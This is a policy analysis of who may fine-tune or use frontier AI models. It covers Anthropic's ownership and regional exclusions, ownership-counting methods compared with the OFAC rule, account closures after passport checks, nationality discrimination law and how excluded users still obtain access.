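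Those results, which Microsoft AI publishes on its sales page, show why a company might want to fine-tune a model even when it can already use stronger ones. AT&T's tuned version of Code 2 Flash beat GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of AT&T's 5G network, at a fiftieth of the cost. The test cases were kept out of the training data. Optimizely, which makes software for running website experiments, raised a Microsoft model's score from 66.1 to 83.6 on Mark-Bench, which tests how well models write code for such experiments.

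Woven by Toyota, the carmaker's software company, tuned Code 2 Flash on its past corrections to code that broke an automotive safety standard. In 44% of the cases it examined where a frontier model's correction had needed human rework, the tuned model produced a correction that was ready to use. Woven by Toyota does not report how often the tuned model failed where the frontier model had succeeded. The seller chose all of these examples, which are customers' accounts of narrow tasks.

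The customers on the page are large or well-established companies. Woven by Toyota has a Japanese parent, so Microsoft does not reserve tuning of its MAI models for American-owned firms. Beyond that, its selection criteria are unknown. Negotiation lets a seller learn who a customer is and who owns it, probably in more detail than an automated ID check would. It also lets the seller turn a company away without citing a rule.

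It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google negotiates similar arrangements for its newest models. OpenAI's notices do not rule them out, since they announce the end of only "self-serve" fine-tuning. OpenAI also says some customers may be able to reserve dedicated capacity through its sales team and keep using a model after its shutdown date, but this applies to running an old model, not training a new one.

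### What identity and country rules still control

The main obstacle to fine-tuning OpenAI's newest models is that OpenAI doesn't sell this service. No customer can open a fine-tuning account there, regardless of location, nationality or ownership. Identity and country rules still affect ordinary access, including who may send requests to the newest models, use features that require verification, or reach the same models through a cloud provider. Anthropic's ownership rule likewise determines who may use Claude, and Foundry's May list included no Claude model to fine-tune.

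The Russian citizen in Auckland could use OpenAI's advanced models through a verified private account, but she could not fine-tune them. Her employer, whose majority owner is in Beijing, could continue fine-tuning o4-mini on Azure until at least April 2027, if one of its subscriptions was already doing so before the model retired in October and Microsoft does not object to the owner.

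## How do the rules on Chinese-owned companies work?

Anthropic turns away any customer owned or controlled by companies or people in an unsupported country, even if the customer works entirely in a supported one. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they sell to Singapore subsidiaries of three Chinese companies. Anthropic's rule excludes those subsidiaries.

### Anthropic's rule of September 2025

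Anthropic originally restricted access by location. For example, its March 2024 terms for Claude on Google's Vertex platform allowed customers and their users to access the service only in supported countries and regions (Anthropic, 2024). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore met that condition if its staff worked in Singapore.

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic extended the restriction to ownership. Its announcement bars any organization whose owners subject it to control from a place where Anthropic doesn't allow its products, wherever the organization operates. This "includes" entities in which companies based in such places hold a stake of more than 50%, directly or indirectly. Because the word "includes" doesn't limit the rule to majority ownership, a smaller Chinese stake is enough if it brings control.

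The rule covers majority owners in every country missing from Anthropic's supported list, although the announcement names only China. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* adds three more countries. In November 2026, the missing countries also included Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Myanmar and Yemen, according to *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A Singapore company with a majority owner in Belarus is therefore treated the same as one with a majority owner in China.

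Anthropic's main argument was that companies controlled by authoritarian states can be legally forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their employees would prefer. Such a company could use Claude to build applications that end up serving a hostile military. It could also use Claude to improve its own AI, for instance through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and then compete with American and allied firms.

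The argument about compulsion explains why Anthropic looks at a customer's owners, since a parent company in Beijing can give orders to a subsidiary anywhere. The same argument would also justify restricting Chinese citizens who work for companies with acceptable owners, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't do. Anthropic doesn't name a law, but the one most often cited in this debate, China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, requires citizens as well as organizations to assist intelligence work.

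Distillation is a weaker reason for a separate rule, because Anthropic already prohibited it. The 2024 Vertex terms forbid all customers from training competing models on the service without approval. The ownership rule also excludes companies in advance, which is useful if Anthropic expects it could not detect a breach or could not enforce the contract against a company whose assets are in China.

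The rule took effect immediately and covered customers who reached Claude through a cloud provider, according to The Decoder, which called it the first such move by a major US AI company. The *Financial Times* named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies it could affect. An Anthropic executive told the newspaper that the effect on revenue would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The rule was also in line with the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

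### The wording since November 2026

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules on October 8 that took effect on November 12. The ownership test is in a separate document, the Supported Regions Policy, although many reports describe it as part of the usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* only forbids customers to use Claude, or give others access to it, "in violation of" the Supported Regions Policy. Anthropic's commercial terms make both policies binding on business customers.

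Under the new wording, the restriction applies to any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or is controlled or majority-owned by people or organizations there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), from the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, describes the same test and adds that majority control can be direct or indirect and that registration in a third country makes no difference.

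| Element | Announcement of September 2025 | Policy since November 12, 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Not a test; foreign incorporation is no defense | Incorporation in an unsupported region excludes the customer |
| Headquarters | Counts for the owner | Counts for the customer too |
| Majority ownership | More than 50%, directly or indirectly | A majority stake, directly or indirectly |
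| Whose ownership counts | Companies headquartered in unsupported regions | People and organizations in unsupported regions |
| Control | Control that results from the ownership structure | Control as an alternative to a majority stake |
| Where the customer operates | Irrelevant | Irrelevant; the location and citizenship of staff don't matter either |
| Ways of reaching Claude | Direct and through cloud providers | Claude.ai, Claude Code, the API, cloud platforms and resellers |

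Both newspapers report that Anthropic called the change a clarification of existing policy. That is accurate for the typical case, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, which the 2025 rule already excluded. The change matters more for two other groups.

The new wording directly covers ownership by individuals. The 50% test of 2025 counted only shares that companies held. If a woman in Shanghai personally owned all of a Singapore start-up, Anthropic had to rely on the broader sentence about control to exclude it.

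The other group is foreign companies' subsidiaries in China. A German carmaker's wholly owned subsidiary in Shanghai has no Chinese owner, so the 2025 ownership test did not apply to it, although its staff could not use Claude from China. The 2026 wording excludes the subsidiary because it is incorporated in Shanghai. If it sends an engineer to Stuttgart for a month, she apparently remains excluded there, while the parent company's own employees in the same office can use Claude.

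It is less clear who counts as a person "there". EconoTimes' summary suggests that Anthropic looks at where an owner lives, so a Chinese citizen who has settled in Singapore and owns a company there would pass. Kommersant describes control by "Russian persons" and by persons "from" unsupported jurisdictions, which could refer to nationality as well as residence. The difference matters to many founders who have left China or Russia but still hold its passport. The rule for employees is clearer, because Kommersant states that their citizenship is irrelevant.

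A similar question is whether employees can keep private accounts. Sputnik reports that the restriction applies to all staff of an excluded organization wherever they are, which could be read as banning them from Claude even at home. Kommersant reports that organizations lose access regardless of where their staff are, which fits the rest of the policy better. If so, the New Zealand-born colleague in the Auckland example can keep a personal subscription.

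### Counting ownership through a chain

The words "directly or indirectly" do not determine how to count a stake that passes through several companies. Suppose a Beijing firm owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 70% of a company in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing firm's share of the Singapore company's profits:

0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, or 42%.

By this method, the Singapore company is not majority Chinese-owned. The alternative method follows majority control link by link, as in the earlier example of a 36% stake that brought control. The holding company then counts as Chinese, and so does its entire 70% stake in the Singapore company.

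Anthropic's 2025 announcement doesn't specify a method for the 50% test. The method doesn't matter in this case, because the Beijing firm controls the Singapore company through its ownership at both levels, so the announcement's general sentence about control applies. Kommersant describes the 2026 test as direct or indirect "majority control", which also suggests assessing each level of ownership separately.

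Multiplication can also produce the opposite error, overstating control. Suppose the Beijing firm owns 20% of the Singapore company directly and 45% of a holding company that owns the other 80%. Its economic stake is 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.56, or 56%. Yet if the holding company's other shareholders vote together, they control both companies, and the Beijing firm could lose every vote despite receiving most of the profits. Whether the rules apply to a company like this depends on the method used, and Anthropic has not announced one.

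### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

The US Treasury faces the same problem when it enforces financial sanctions. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of blocked persons. Americans must freeze their assets and may not do business with them. Blocked persons could evade the sanctions by trading through unlisted companies, so OFAC also treats a company as blocked if one or more blocked persons own a total of 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly.

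OFAC's guidance settles three points that Anthropic's published wording leaves to interpretation:

- An indirect stake counts only if it runs through a company that blocked persons own to at least 50%. It then counts in full, without multiplication. If a blocked person owns half of company A and A owns half of company B, both are blocked, although the person's economic stake in B is only 25%.
- OFAC adds the stakes of different blocked persons together, even if it blocked them under different sanctions programs. Two unrelated owners with 25% each are enough. OFAC adopted this approach in August 2014.
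- Control without ownership does not trigger the rule. OFAC advises caution in dealing with a company that a blocked person controls through a smaller stake, since it may add that company to the list later, but the company is not automatically blocked.

The next table applies OFAC's method to several ownership structures for a Singapore company, treating the Chinese shareholders as if they were blocked persons. All other shareholders are from supported countries.

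| Chinese stake in the Singapore company | Multiplied stake | OFAC's method | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of a holding company that owns 70% | 42% | 70%: covered | Covered through control |
| Two Chinese firms with 30% each | 60% | 60%: covered | Probably covered |
| 20% directly, plus 45% of a holding company that owns 80% | 56% | 20%: not covered | Unclear |
| One Chinese firm with exactly 50% | 50% | 50%: covered | No majority; depends on control |
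| One Chinese firm with 45% that appoints most of the board | 45% | 45%: not covered | Probably covered through control |

It is unclear whether the rule covers a company in which two Chinese firms each own 30%. In 2025, Anthropic wrote of entities more than half owned "by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". The plural "companies" suggests adding the two stakes, but "entities" is also plural, so the sentence could describe many subsidiaries with one parent each. EconoTimes reports a 2026 wording with the same ambiguity, in which "people or organizations" own a majority stake. Anthropic's reasoning supports adding the stakes, because if the Chinese government can compel either shareholder, it can compel both, and together they can outvote the other owners.

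That reasoning works less well if one of the 30% shareholders is Chinese and the other Russian, because neither government could command a majority alone. OFAC would still add the two stakes, since its rule is based on ownership, whether or not the owners act together. Anthropic would have to decide whether its 50% test works the same way or only indicates control from a particular country.

OFAC's rule is also easier to apply because the blocked persons are on a public list, so a bank that knows a customer's shareholders can check their names against it. Anthropic's rule covers every company based in an unsupported country and, since November, every person there, so someone has to find out where each significant shareholder is. The headquarters test shortens this work for large groups. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have their headquarters in Hangzhou, Beijing and Shenzhen, so they count as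 Chinese under this test. Someone who checked only their place of incorporation or only their shareholders might not classify them as Chinese, because all three are incorporated in the Cayman Islands and have many foreign shareholders. Tencent's largest shareholder has for years been Prosus, a Dutch investment company.

### OpenAI and Google in Singapore

A *Financial Times* investigation in July 2026 covered those three companies. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of all three, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). The parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military. Constantin describes the sales as legal.

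Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore can buy from OpenAI, whose country list applies only to a customer's location. Anthropic also considers who owns the customer, and would refuse the subsidiary because its direct parent is in Hangzhou.

OpenAI can block requests from China, but an employee of the subsidiary in Singapore can send a question on behalf of a team in Hangzhou and forward the answer, and the traffic will look the same as ordinary local use. Anthropic based its 2025 rule on this possibility, though the confirmed sales are not evidence that any of the three subsidiaries did it. A defender of OpenAI's approach could argue that the subsidiary's staff in Singapore are as accountable to Singaporean law as any other customer's.

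OpenAI has since tightened its rules for third-party platforms that give users direct access to its models, such as model routers, which forward requests to the models of several developers. It announced on October 21, 2026, that it would screen these platforms, and the screening began on November 20. EconoTimes reports that the platforms must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, but it doesn't mention any check on who owns the platforms or their users. A Chinese-owned subsidiary that buys directly from OpenAI is not such a platform unless it passes the access on. OpenAI's business verification also did not ask about shareholders in the version published by August, a month after the *Financial Times* report.

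### Models sold through other companies

Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell other developers' models on their cloud platforms, and customers there can face both the developer's and the seller's rules. Anthropic's rule applies to Claude regardless of the seller. Its policy covers customers of cloud providers and authorized resellers, and Kommersant confirms that the ownership test extends to them. So a Chinese-owned company in Singapore that Anthropic has turned away cannot legitimately get Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry.

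It is unclear whether Microsoft applies its own ownership test to the OpenAI models on Foundry, or whether Amazon applies one to the open-weight models on Bedrock. If Microsoft does not, a shareholder in Beijing could make a Foundry customer ineligible for Claude but not for OpenAI's models.

Anthropic makes the rule, but when it sells through a cloud provider, Amazon or Microsoft holds the customer's billing account, contract and payment details. Unless the provider shares these records or runs the check itself, Anthropic may know little more than that the customer exists.

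The obligation also applies to businesses that build Claude into their own software. Anthropic forbids customers to give "others (including end users)" access that violates the Supported Regions Policy. For example, an American company that sells a Claude-based contract-review tool must not offer it to Baidu's Singapore subsidiary. To comply fully, the company would have to find out who owns its business customers. A small software company probably knows much less about that than a bank or a cloud provider does, and Anthropic's usage policy does not explain how to find out.

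### How Anthropic checks ownership

Anthropic has not published a procedure for determining who owns a customer. Like OpenAI, it uses Persona for identity and business verification. Under Anthropic's instructions, an individual needs a physical government-issued photo ID and a phone with a camera, and an organization must supply identifying information such as its legal name. A legal name is enough to look up a company in a public register, but some registers don't list shareholders, and those that name a foreign parent company usually don't show who owns it.

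On the same page, Anthropic promises to use verification data only "to confirm who you are." That would allow an ownership check only if Anthropic regards a company's owners as part of the company's identity.

Anthropic can also ask customers about their ownership. Its terms for schools contain the same clause on supported regions as its commercial terms, followed by a duty to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. A duty like this would let Anthropic request a shareholder register from a business whose ownership looked doubtful. If a customer breaks the rules, Anthropic can issue a warning or slow down, suspend or close the account.

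The usual triggers for an identity check seem to have little to do with ownership. Anthropic began introducing identity screening in April 2026 and can check users who connect from an unsupported region or resell access without permission, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would not trigger a check on either ground if its staff connect from Singapore and don't resell access. Anthropic would most likely notice the subsidiary because of a well-known name, during negotiations over a large contract, or through a tip. The ownership rule is therefore probably most effective against companies like Tencent and least effective against a small firm with a nominee shareholder.

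EconoTimes collected user reports of identity checks from around the date the new wording took effect. One subscriber wrote that a review had accepted a Chinese passport but that Anthropic later revoked access. Another passed a check on October 31, faced a second one on November 12, and lost the account. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports.

These accounts suggest that a Chinese passport does not by itself disqualify a user, since some users who showed one kept access. Anthropic may have closed accounts because of location, suspected resale or an employer's ownership, or its decisions may have been inconsistent. No user reported that Anthropic had asked who owned their company. By November 12, Anthropic had not released totals for identity checks or account closures.

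## Who is shut out?

Location excludes far more people than any other test. About 21% of the world's population lives in countries missing from OpenAI's list of supported countries, and about 28% in countries missing from Anthropic's. The other tests also affect people in supported countries, such as Russians abroad who lost their Claude accounts after showing a passport, and European staff of Chinese-owned companies.

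### Countries missing from the lists

OpenAI's June 2026 list of supported countries for its API leaves out eight UN members. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* left out the same eight and 13 more, nine of them in Africa. Anthropic's list has probably changed little since. *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), from the independent Russian news site Meduza, compared the May and November versions and found them identical. The 11 countries that Sputnik named as missing in November were also missing in April.

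The population figures in the table are the United Nations' estimates for mid-2025, from its *World Population Prospects 2024*.

| Missing from | Countries, with population in millions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists | China 1,416; Russia 144; Iran 92; Venezuela 29; North Korea 27; Syria 26; Cuba 11; Belarus 9 | 1,754 |
| Anthropic's list only | Ethiopia 135; DR Congo 113; Myanmar 55; Sudan 52; Afghanistan 44; Yemen 42; Mali 25; Somalia 20; South Sudan 12; Libya 7; Nicaragua 7; Central African Republic 6; Eritrea 4 | 522 |

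The world's population was about 8,232 million, which gives these shares:

- OpenAI: 1,754 / 8,232 = 21.3%
- Anthropic: (1,754 + 522) / 8,232 = 27.6%

China accounts for four fifths of the people OpenAI excludes. Without China, OpenAI's share falls to 4.1% and Anthropic's to 10.4%, so Anthropic excludes about two and a half times as many people. The UN counts Hong Kong and Macao separately from China. Neither is on either company's list, and including them would raise both shares by 0.1 percentage points. All these figures count residents, not lost customers. Many people in Ethiopia or the DR Congo have no internet connection, and Chinese users have capable models from domestic developers.

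The lists of supported countries do not strictly follow wars or forms of government. Both developers support Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti and Turkmenistan, and the one-party states Vietnam and Laos. OpenAI also supports Afghanistan, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen. Kosovo is on neither list, although all four of its neighbors are on both.

Anthropic attributes its restrictions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" and gives no reasons for individual countries. Its argument that authoritarian states can compel companies to cooperate seems to apply to Vietnam too. US sanctions explain part of the pattern. The United States has had sanctions programs for most of the 13 countries that only Anthropic leaves out, but these programs target named people and organizations and don't require a seller to avoid the whole country. Iraq and Lebanon have had them too. Syria is still missing from both lists,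 although the United States ended its general sanctions program there in June 2025.

Parts of Ukraine are also excluded. Anthropic's list includes the country except for Crimea and the Donetsk, Kherson, Luhansk and Zaporizhzhia regions, according to *Anthropic исключила Крым и новые регионы РФ из зоны доступа* (2026), an article by the state-supported Russian outlet Life.ru. The exclusion applies to whole regions, so it appears to cover any towns there that Ukraine's government holds. Life.ru presented the exclusion as news in November, but if Meduza's comparison is right, it dates from May or earlier.

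People in an unsupported country who get past the location filter can still lose their accounts. Users in Russia began reporting closures on October 1, 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). One was Roman Maresov, head of e-commerce at the Russian internet company Yandex, who published the letter Anthropic sent him. Another had paid $200 a month for more than a year. In its letters, Anthropic cited suspicious signals that pointed to a breach of its rules.

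By the end of November, up to 90% of active Claude accounts in Russia may have run into restrictions, ranging from a request for ID to a complete block. Life.ru's *Claude закрывает двери* (2026) attributes this estimate to Ivan Kopylov, a technical lead at the Russian company MWS AI. An outsider can't count Anthropic's accounts, so the figure is at best an informed guess.

### Accounts closed after passport checks

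In late October, Russians living outside Russia also reported losing access. The most detailed account comes from a Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand on a four-year visa, without permanent residence, which is almost the same situation as the worker's in the Auckland example. According to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), he paid for Claude and used it for work and personal projects, including through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When prompted to verify his identity, he uploaded his Russian passport, and Anthropic immediately blocked his account, two days after charging him for the subscription. "No explanation, no warning, just suspended," he wrote, as Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports.

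Russians in Georgia and Armenia, where Anthropic also offers its services, told similar stories. One user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team wrote that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. The letter did not identify a violation, and nobody has confirmed that it is genuine. Another user could still export his data but not send new requests, and his appeal failed.

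Chinese passport holders had mixed results, as in the November reports described earlier. Meduza also found some who had passed the check. Some users told EconoTimes that they could not change their selected document type when Anthropic requested a second ID, and that support pages kept redirecting them.

Anthropic had not commented on the Russian complaints when Meduza published its report on October 29. Neither its regional policy nor its *Identity verification on Claude* page mentions nationality or citizenship. Anthropic accepts original photo IDs from "most countries", which the page does not list, while OpenAI requires an ID from a country it supports. The section of Anthropic's page on bans that follow verification explains only that Anthropic may close accounts for various reasons, including repeated policy violations. It refers users who disagree to an appeal form.

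Several explanations fit the New Zealand case:

- Anthropic may have an unpublished rule against Russian passports or Russian citizens. The immediate block makes this plausible. The Chinese passports that passed are evidence against a rule for all unsupported countries, but not against one for Russia alone.
- Anthropic may have used the passport to infer where he lived. Meduza notes that Anthropic blocked even Russians abroad who had no residence permit elsewhere. Someone who shows only a Russian passport could be a resident of Russia who connects through a virtual private network. New Zealand's visas are electronic, so this subscriber may have had no local card to show.
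- The account may already have been under suspicion, for instance because of an earlier login from Russia. Anthropic checks only selected accounts, so the people it asks for ID are not a random sample of its users.
- He may have worked remotely for a Russian company. The reports do not identify his employer.

*Claude устроил россиянам паспортный контроль* (2026), an article on the Russian computer-security site SecurityLab, concludes that a block after a user shows a Russian passport doesn't prove that the passport caused it. The article also says that accounts in Hong Kong were blocked in early October and that users from supported countries have trouble with the document check too. The reports don't describe any Russian passport that passed, but users whose checks went smoothly have little reason to post about it.

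A closure can also cost the user money. According to SecurityLab, Anthropic usually doesn't refund subscriptions, but its support staff can review individual requests. Users in the European Economic Area and the UK may get a refund within 14 days of purchase.

### Companies excluded because of their owners

The companies most often named in connection with Anthropic's ownership rule are large Chinese technology groups and their foreign subsidiaries. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore are used to get around controls and acquire US technology. The rule applies to companies in any industry, regardless of where they were founded. Volvo Cars has been majority-owned by the Chinese group Geely since 2010, so by the published wording a Volvo engineer in Gothenburg could not use Claude for work. Anthropic has not disclosed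 whether it has turned away Volvo or any similar company.

Joint ventures are harder to classify. Like the German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary, a venture incorporated in China is excluded whoever owns it. For ventures incorporated elsewhere, the shares and the contract between the partners matter. Leapmotor International, which sells Chinese electric cars from its base in the Netherlands, passes the majority test because Stellantis, the European and American carmaker, owns 51% and its Chinese partner owns 49%. Stellantis and the Chinese company CATL each own half of a battery venture in Spain, so neither has a majority. Whether CATL "controls" that venture may depend on who appoints the managers and who decides when the partners disagree.

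Raising money can make a start-up eligible or ineligible. Suppose a founder in Shenzhen owns 40% of a Singapore start-up, a Beijing fund owns 15%, and investors in Singapore own the rest. If Anthropic adds the two Chinese stakes together, the start-up is 55% Chinese-owned and is excluded. The start-up then sells new shares to an American fund, giving it 20% of the enlarged company. Each older stake shrinks to four fifths of its size, so the Chinese total falls to 0.8 × 55% = 44%. The start-up now passes the majority test, although it would still be excluded if the founder's shares carried extra votes that gave him control.

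Employees can be excluded along with their company. Meduza lists companies registered in an unsupported region as barred from Claude, along with their employees, even those in a supported region. This supports the stricter of the two readings discussed earlier, in which such an employee may not use Claude even on a private account. Meduza does not list employees of companies that are only owned from an unsupported region, such as the Singapore company in the Auckland example. A programmer in Tbilisi would thus be more restricted, at least on a private account, when working for a Moscow company than for a Georgian company with a Moscow owner.

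Meduza also found that the page had not changed since May 12. If so, the wording that newspapers reported as taking effect in November had been in place for at least six months. A Russian employee who lost an account in October could therefore have been breaking a rule already in force.

### People without an accepted ID, and people who refuse

An ID requirement also excludes people whose country and employer are acceptable. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Most were unlikely to be customers for frontier models, since many were children and most lived in poor countries. An adult customer is more likely to have the wrong kind of ID than to have none. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse expired documents, temporary paper IDs and digital driver's licenses, so someone whose license is in the mail or only on a phone needs another document.

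Political exiles can be unable to renew the passports they would use as ID. Belarus stopped issuing passports at its embassies in September 2023, so a Belarusian in Warsaw who fears arrest at home may have an expired passport and no safe way to replace it. OpenAI would accept a Polish residence permit as ID. Anthropic gives passports, driver's licenses, and state or national identity cards as examples of acceptable documents, so the exile can't tell from the list whether a residence permit is enough.

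Organizations also have to give Anthropic a business registration number, which an informal research group or an open-source project with no legal entity may not have.

Other people have the right documents but refuse to hand them over. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that when Anthropic introduced ID checks in April 2026, some users worried about how the company might store and use their data. Anthropic says that Persona, not Anthropic, holds the ID and selfie, that Anthropic can view them when it needs to, such as to review an appeal, and that it doesn't train models on them. That may satisfy people who distrust Anthropic, but not those who distrust Persona or object to face recognition altogether. Anthropic doesn't always require a selfie, and it doesn't explain when it does.

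Refusing verification has more serious consequences at Anthropic than at OpenAI. A customer who declines OpenAI's organization verification keeps its existing access, while SecurityLab reports that Claude may stop responding until the user completes Anthropic's check.

### Losing fine-tuning or losing the model

Most of the people and companies described here lost access to a model, not just to fine-tuning. The table shows what each reason for exclusion affects.

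| Ground for exclusion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Location in an unsupported country | The whole API, including fine-tuning | Claude altogether |
| No accepted ID, or refusal to show it | Some models and features, and reinforcement fine-tuning while it lasted | Claude, if Anthropic requests a check |
| Passport from an unsupported country | Cannot be used for verification; consequences as in the row above | Claude altogether in the reported closures; others kept access |
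| Majority owner in China | No published restriction | Claude altogether, including through cloud providers |

The only ID requirement specific to fine-tuning was OpenAI's, for reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini. While it applied, a Russian developer in Lisbon whose only ID was a Russian passport could not have used that service but could still have fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano.

None of the reported Claude account closures was about fine-tuning. The subscriber in New Zealand lost access to a chatbot and a programming tool. Neither he nor a company that Anthropic excludes because of its owners can train the model, because neither can use it at all.

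### Nationality in discrimination law

Whether a company may refuse a customer because of nationality depends on which country's law applies. Many discrimination laws cover race or national origin but not citizenship. New Zealand's law, the most relevant to the subscriber there, covers citizenship too.

New Zealand's Human Rights Act 1993 prohibits discrimination on the ground of "ethnic or national origins", which section 21 defines to include nationality and citizenship. Under section 44, anyone who supplies goods or services to the public may not refuse them, or treat a customer less favorably, on that ground. Section 65 extends this to rules that don't mention nationality but have the same effect, unless the supplier has a good reason for them. Section 153 makes an exception for New Zealand laws and government policies that distinguish between citizens and others, but not for a private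 company's rules. If Anthropic closed the account because its owner is Russian, he would have an arguable claim, but he would still have to persuade the Human Rights Review Tribunal that the Act applies to a company in San Francisco that sells to him online.

The UK's Equality Act 2010 takes a similar approach. Section 9 includes nationality in the definition of race, and section 29 forbids businesses that serve the public from refusing or ending a service because of race. A company that openly rejected all Russian citizens would find this hard to justify, since the Act has no general defense for direct race discrimination. The Act makes an exception for nationality rules that UK legislation or ministers require, such as sanctions, but not for rules that only US law or company policy requires.

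A rule about documents is easier to defend under the Act. A requirement to show an ID from a supported country excludes Russians more often than Britons, but it also excludes a German whose only license is Russian. The requirement would probably count as indirect discrimination, which section 19 allows if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A developer could argue that its aim is to prevent fraud or misuse. If Anthropic instead requires a residence permit, *Taiwo v Olaigbe* (2016) may help its defense, because the UK Supreme Court held that mistreating someone because of their immigration status is not the same as mistreating them because of their nationality.

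The Act also makes it risky for the company not to explain a block. Under section 136, if, absent another explanation, a court could infer discrimination from the facts, the company must prove that it did not discriminate. A block moments after someone uploads a Russian passport might be enough to shift the burden of proof to Anthropic, which would then have to produce the signals it relied on.

The European Union's Geo-blocking Regulation of 2018 covers location as well as nationality, but only within the EU. Article 4 forbids a trader to apply different conditions of access to electronically supplied services because of a customer's nationality, place of residence or place of establishment. The regulation defines a consumer as a national or resident of an EU country. A Russian who lives in Lisbon therefore qualifies, but one who lives in Moscow does not, and the regulation does not require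 OpenAI or Anthropic to serve Russia. The regulation makes an exception where EU law, or national law that complies with it, prevents the trader from supplying the customer.

The regulation also protects businesses established in the EU that buy a service for their own use, and it does not mention who owns them. A German subsidiary of a Beijing company could argue that Anthropic discriminates indirectly by place of establishment, but the relevant establishment is its parent's, which is outside the EU. The New Zealand and UK laws also fit ownership rules poorly, because Anthropic's rule depends on where the owners are and not on anyone's citizenship, at least if "people there" refers to residence.

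US federal law offers less protection against nationality rules. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, color, religion or national origin, but only in places such as hotels, restaurants and theaters. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that "national origin" does not include citizenship. An older statute, Section 1981, gives everyone within US jurisdiction the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether this stops a private business from refusing non-citizens. In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce*, the Fifth Circuit let a bank deny a credit card to an Indian citizen. Congress amended the statute in 1991, and in *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998) the Second Circuit concluded that the amended version covers private discrimination against non-citizens.

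California's law is broader, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there. The Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to all kinds of businesses and has expressly covered citizenship and immigration status since 2016. In *White v. Square* (2019), a payment company's online terms excluded bankruptcy lawyers. The California Supreme Court held that a lawyer who visited the website intending to sign up could sue without first accepting the terms. A Russian citizen in San Francisco could try to sue on the same basis if a developer turned them away because of their passport. The Act protects people within California, so it would probably not help the subscriber in New Zealand. A developer might also argue that federal export law requires it to distinguish by nationality, and the US government's June 2026 order on foreign nationals makes that defense worth considering.

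No court appears to have applied any of these laws to an AI developer that refused a customer because of nationality. News reports on the October closures describe appeals to Anthropic but no lawsuits. The subscriber in New Zealand has a cheaper option than suing, because the country's Privacy Act 2020 covers foreign companies that do business there and entitles him to request the personal information Anthropic holds about him. Anthropic could withhold some of it on grounds listed in the Act, but the rest might show whether the closure had to do with his passport, his connection or his employer.

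## How do excluded users obtain access anyway?

Excluded users reach closed models through overseas affiliates, cloud accounts, unauthorized resellers and accounts that someone else has verified. In a large study of preprints from 2022 to 2024, before OpenAI asked for ID, scientists in countries where ChatGPT was not offered seemed to use it at least as much as scientists elsewhere. Buyers now pay extra for verified accounts that may soon stop working, and resellers often seem to deliver a different model from the one they advertise. Excluded users probably gain access to fine-tuning less often than to prompting, though nobody seems to have measured this.

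### ChatGPT in scientific papers

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether OpenAI's country list kept scientists from using ChatGPT. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate", so the researchers could train a classifier to tell abstracts written before ChatGPT existed from copies that ChatGPT had polished. They ran the classifier on preprints (papers posted before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv, and compared papers that had no author in a supported country with the rest.

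By August 2023, the classifier flagged 22.29% of preprints from China as written with ChatGPT's help, compared with 11.07% from supported countries. The table shows the difference between unsupported and supported countries in percentage points, adjusted for subject and month. A positive number means more use where ChatGPT was unavailable.

| Preprints compared | November 30, 2022, to February 5, 2023 | November 30, 2022, to March 2024 |
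|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 | +7.9 |
| arXiv | −2.1 | +2.2 |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 | +2.2 |

The differences over the longer period are statistically significant, but those in the first ten weeks are not. The early weeks matter because ChatGPT had no major public rival then, so the classifier was unlikely to have detected use of another model. But there was little use to compare so soon after launch. The early arXiv estimate is compatible with a range from about 4.6 points less use in unsupported countries to 0.5 points more.

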